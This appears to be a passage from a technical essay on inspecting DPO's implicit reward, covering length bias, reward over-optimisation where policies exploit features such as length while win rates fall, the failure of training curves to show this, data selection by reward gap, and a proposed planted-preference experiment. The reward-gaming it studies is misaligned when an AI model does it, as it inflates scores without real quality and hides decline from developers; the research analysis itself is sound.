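The fourth premise guarantees that the implicit reward is faithful to the policy, but only in a trivial sense. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 means by definition that the policy is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely than the reference model to write the response. An explicit reward has no such guarantee, because reinforcement learning may fail to produce the behaviour that the reward scores highly.

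Inspecting the reward is useful if it lets us predict what the policy will do on new prompts. The guarantee helps much less with this, because it applies only to responses that someone has already written down and scored. A response that becomes 22,000 times more likely may still be too rare to ever appear, and another that nobody thought to score may have gained far more probability. An inspector can find such responses by sampling from the policy, but the samples already show how the policy behaves.

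### Length bias

Length is a good test of useful faithfulness. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human preferences. In both, the chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 versus 35.2 for summaries. The DPO policies still wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data.

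The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. Someone who inspected the reward only on the preference data would therefore have missed the length bias, even though the policy was writing at double the usual length. Park and colleagues attribute this to the reward favouring length on text unlike its training data.

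Part of that correlation may be arithmetic. On the policy's own text, the average token score at each point is β times the KL divergence there, which is never negative, so longer answers tend to accumulate higher totals even if the policy has no preference for length. For example, if β is 0.1 and the divergence averages 0.05 per token, answers of 100 tokens would score about 0.5 on average, and answers of 200 tokens about 1. Park and colleagues found the correlation even in policies trained with a penalty on length, which fits this explanation. The correlation is therefore not a clean measure of what caused answers to double in length, though the doubling itself is real.

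Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran a similar regression on models of several sizes. Length explained more of the variance in smaller models and in those held closer to the reference model. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length. The arithmetic effect would apply here too, but it does not obviously explain the difference between model sizes.

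Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts α times the number of tokens from the reward in the KL-regularised objective. The same derivation as before then leads to a DPO loss with one extra term:

−log σ( r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r) + α|y_c| − α|y_r| )

Here |y| is the length of a response in tokens. With α = 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if its chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns more from pairs whose chosen response is shorter.

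In the dialogue experiment, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch (a full pass through the data). By then its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and further training only increased their length and the KL divergence. The regularised policy improved throughout two epochs and ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and answers little more than half as long. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss is itself sensitive to length. Its correction shortened outputs by 10 to 40% while improving performance.

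A developer can write this kind of correction only for a property they have already identified and can measure. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not prevent other kinds of exploitation.

### Over-optimisation and its warning signs

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how over-optimising an explicit reward affects true quality. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgement and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. They then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold-standard score.

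DPO has no proxy that a developer can watch in this way, but its policies deteriorate too. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops widening the gap between a pair's responses once it reaches a set margin. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates judged by GPT-4 first rose and then fell. At low β, which constrains the policy only weakly, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated earliest, and IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two. Penalising length did not prevent the deterioration, so length was not the only feature that the policies exploited.

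For DPO, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy and the training loss both had almost no relation to the policy's win rate. A developer watching the usual training curves would see nothing unusual as the policy got worse.

The average implicit reward of chosen responses on held-out data is more informative. If the reference model was first fine-tuned on chosen responses, this average roughly tracks how far the trained model has drifted from it. As the average fell, win rates rose to a peak and then declined. A falling average can therefore accompany either improvement or deterioration, and the average alone does not show where the peak is.

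To locate the peak, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for explicit rewards:

win rate ≈ d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). But fitting a and b requires an outside judge to measure win rates at several checkpoints, which already shows the developer which of them is best. An explicit reward has the same weakness when the policy is training against it, since its score can keep rising as quality falls. A developer can still check any policy with a separately trained reward model, but not with the policy's own implicit reward, because the policy is already optimal for that reward.

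### Using the implicit reward to examine data

The implicit reward may be more useful for examining preference data than the policy. Subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's cancels the offset that makes scores on different prompts hard to compare, so a developer can sort a whole dataset by the resulting gap. Qi and colleagues did this with an existing DPO model based on Llama 3 and its SFT checkpoint. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, trained other models on them, and compared the results with training on the full dataset and on a random 10%.

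The table gives reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and DPO policies' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, all in per cent.

| Dataset | Reward model: selected | Full | Random | DPO policy: selected | Full | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 70.1 | 68.8 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 78.1 | 71.9 | 20.6 | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 73.9 | 70.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
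| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 75.6 | 73.9 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 18.6 |

The selected pairs beat the random ones every time. They also matched or beat the full dataset for DPO, but for reward models they did so on only one of the four datasets. The implicit reward therefore contains information about the data that other models can use, including models from a different family than the one that computed it.

A small gap is harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues describe such pairs as difficult borderline cases and argue that their gradients are largest when the gap is near zero. But the weight in the DPO gradient keeps rising as the gap becomes negative, from 0.5 towards 1. Their method ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it first selects those where the scoring model scores the rejected response furthest above the preferred one. Such a pair might contain a labelling mistake, a subtle distinction the model failed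 to capture, or a preference it never learned. The score can help a person find pairs worth reading, but the person still has to work out why it conflicts with the label. Qi and colleagues also warn that the selected data may inherit the scoring model's biases.

### A direct comparison

None of the studies described here trains an explicit and an implicit reward on the same pairs and then uses the same method to inspect what each responds to. Lin's and Razin's teams trained both kinds of reward on the same data but mainly measured how accurately each ranks responses. Sinha and colleagues used the same tools on DPO and PPO but examined the resulting policies, not PPO's reward model or DPO's log-ratio.

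A direct comparison could start from one SFT model and one preference dataset, with several preferences planted in known proportions, such as a preference for bold text or for agreeing with the user. Researchers would train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, then use the explicit reward to train a second policy by reinforcement learning. They would put the two rewards on a common scale by dividing each by its typical gap between the two responses in an ordinary pair. Repeating every run with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

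The five criteria suggest what to measure:

- **Access:** the files and computation needed to score the same set of texts.
- **Attribution:** whether each score changes as predicted when someone adds or removes a planted feature, and whether DPO's token scores locate a planted error better than the explicit model's scores on unfinished text.
- **Decomposition:** how much of each score's variation on new responses a shared set of features, taken from the SFT model, can explain.
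- **Separability:** how completely the researchers can remove one planted preference, by editing the explicit reward or by correcting the DPO loss and retraining, and what this costs in other abilities.
- **Faithfulness:** how well inspectors who do not know what was planted can predict each policy's behaviour on new prompts.

The last test needs a control group of inspectors who see only samples from the DPO policy. If inspectors given the implicit reward predicted the policy's behaviour no better than this group, the log-ratio would have added nothing to reading what the model writes.
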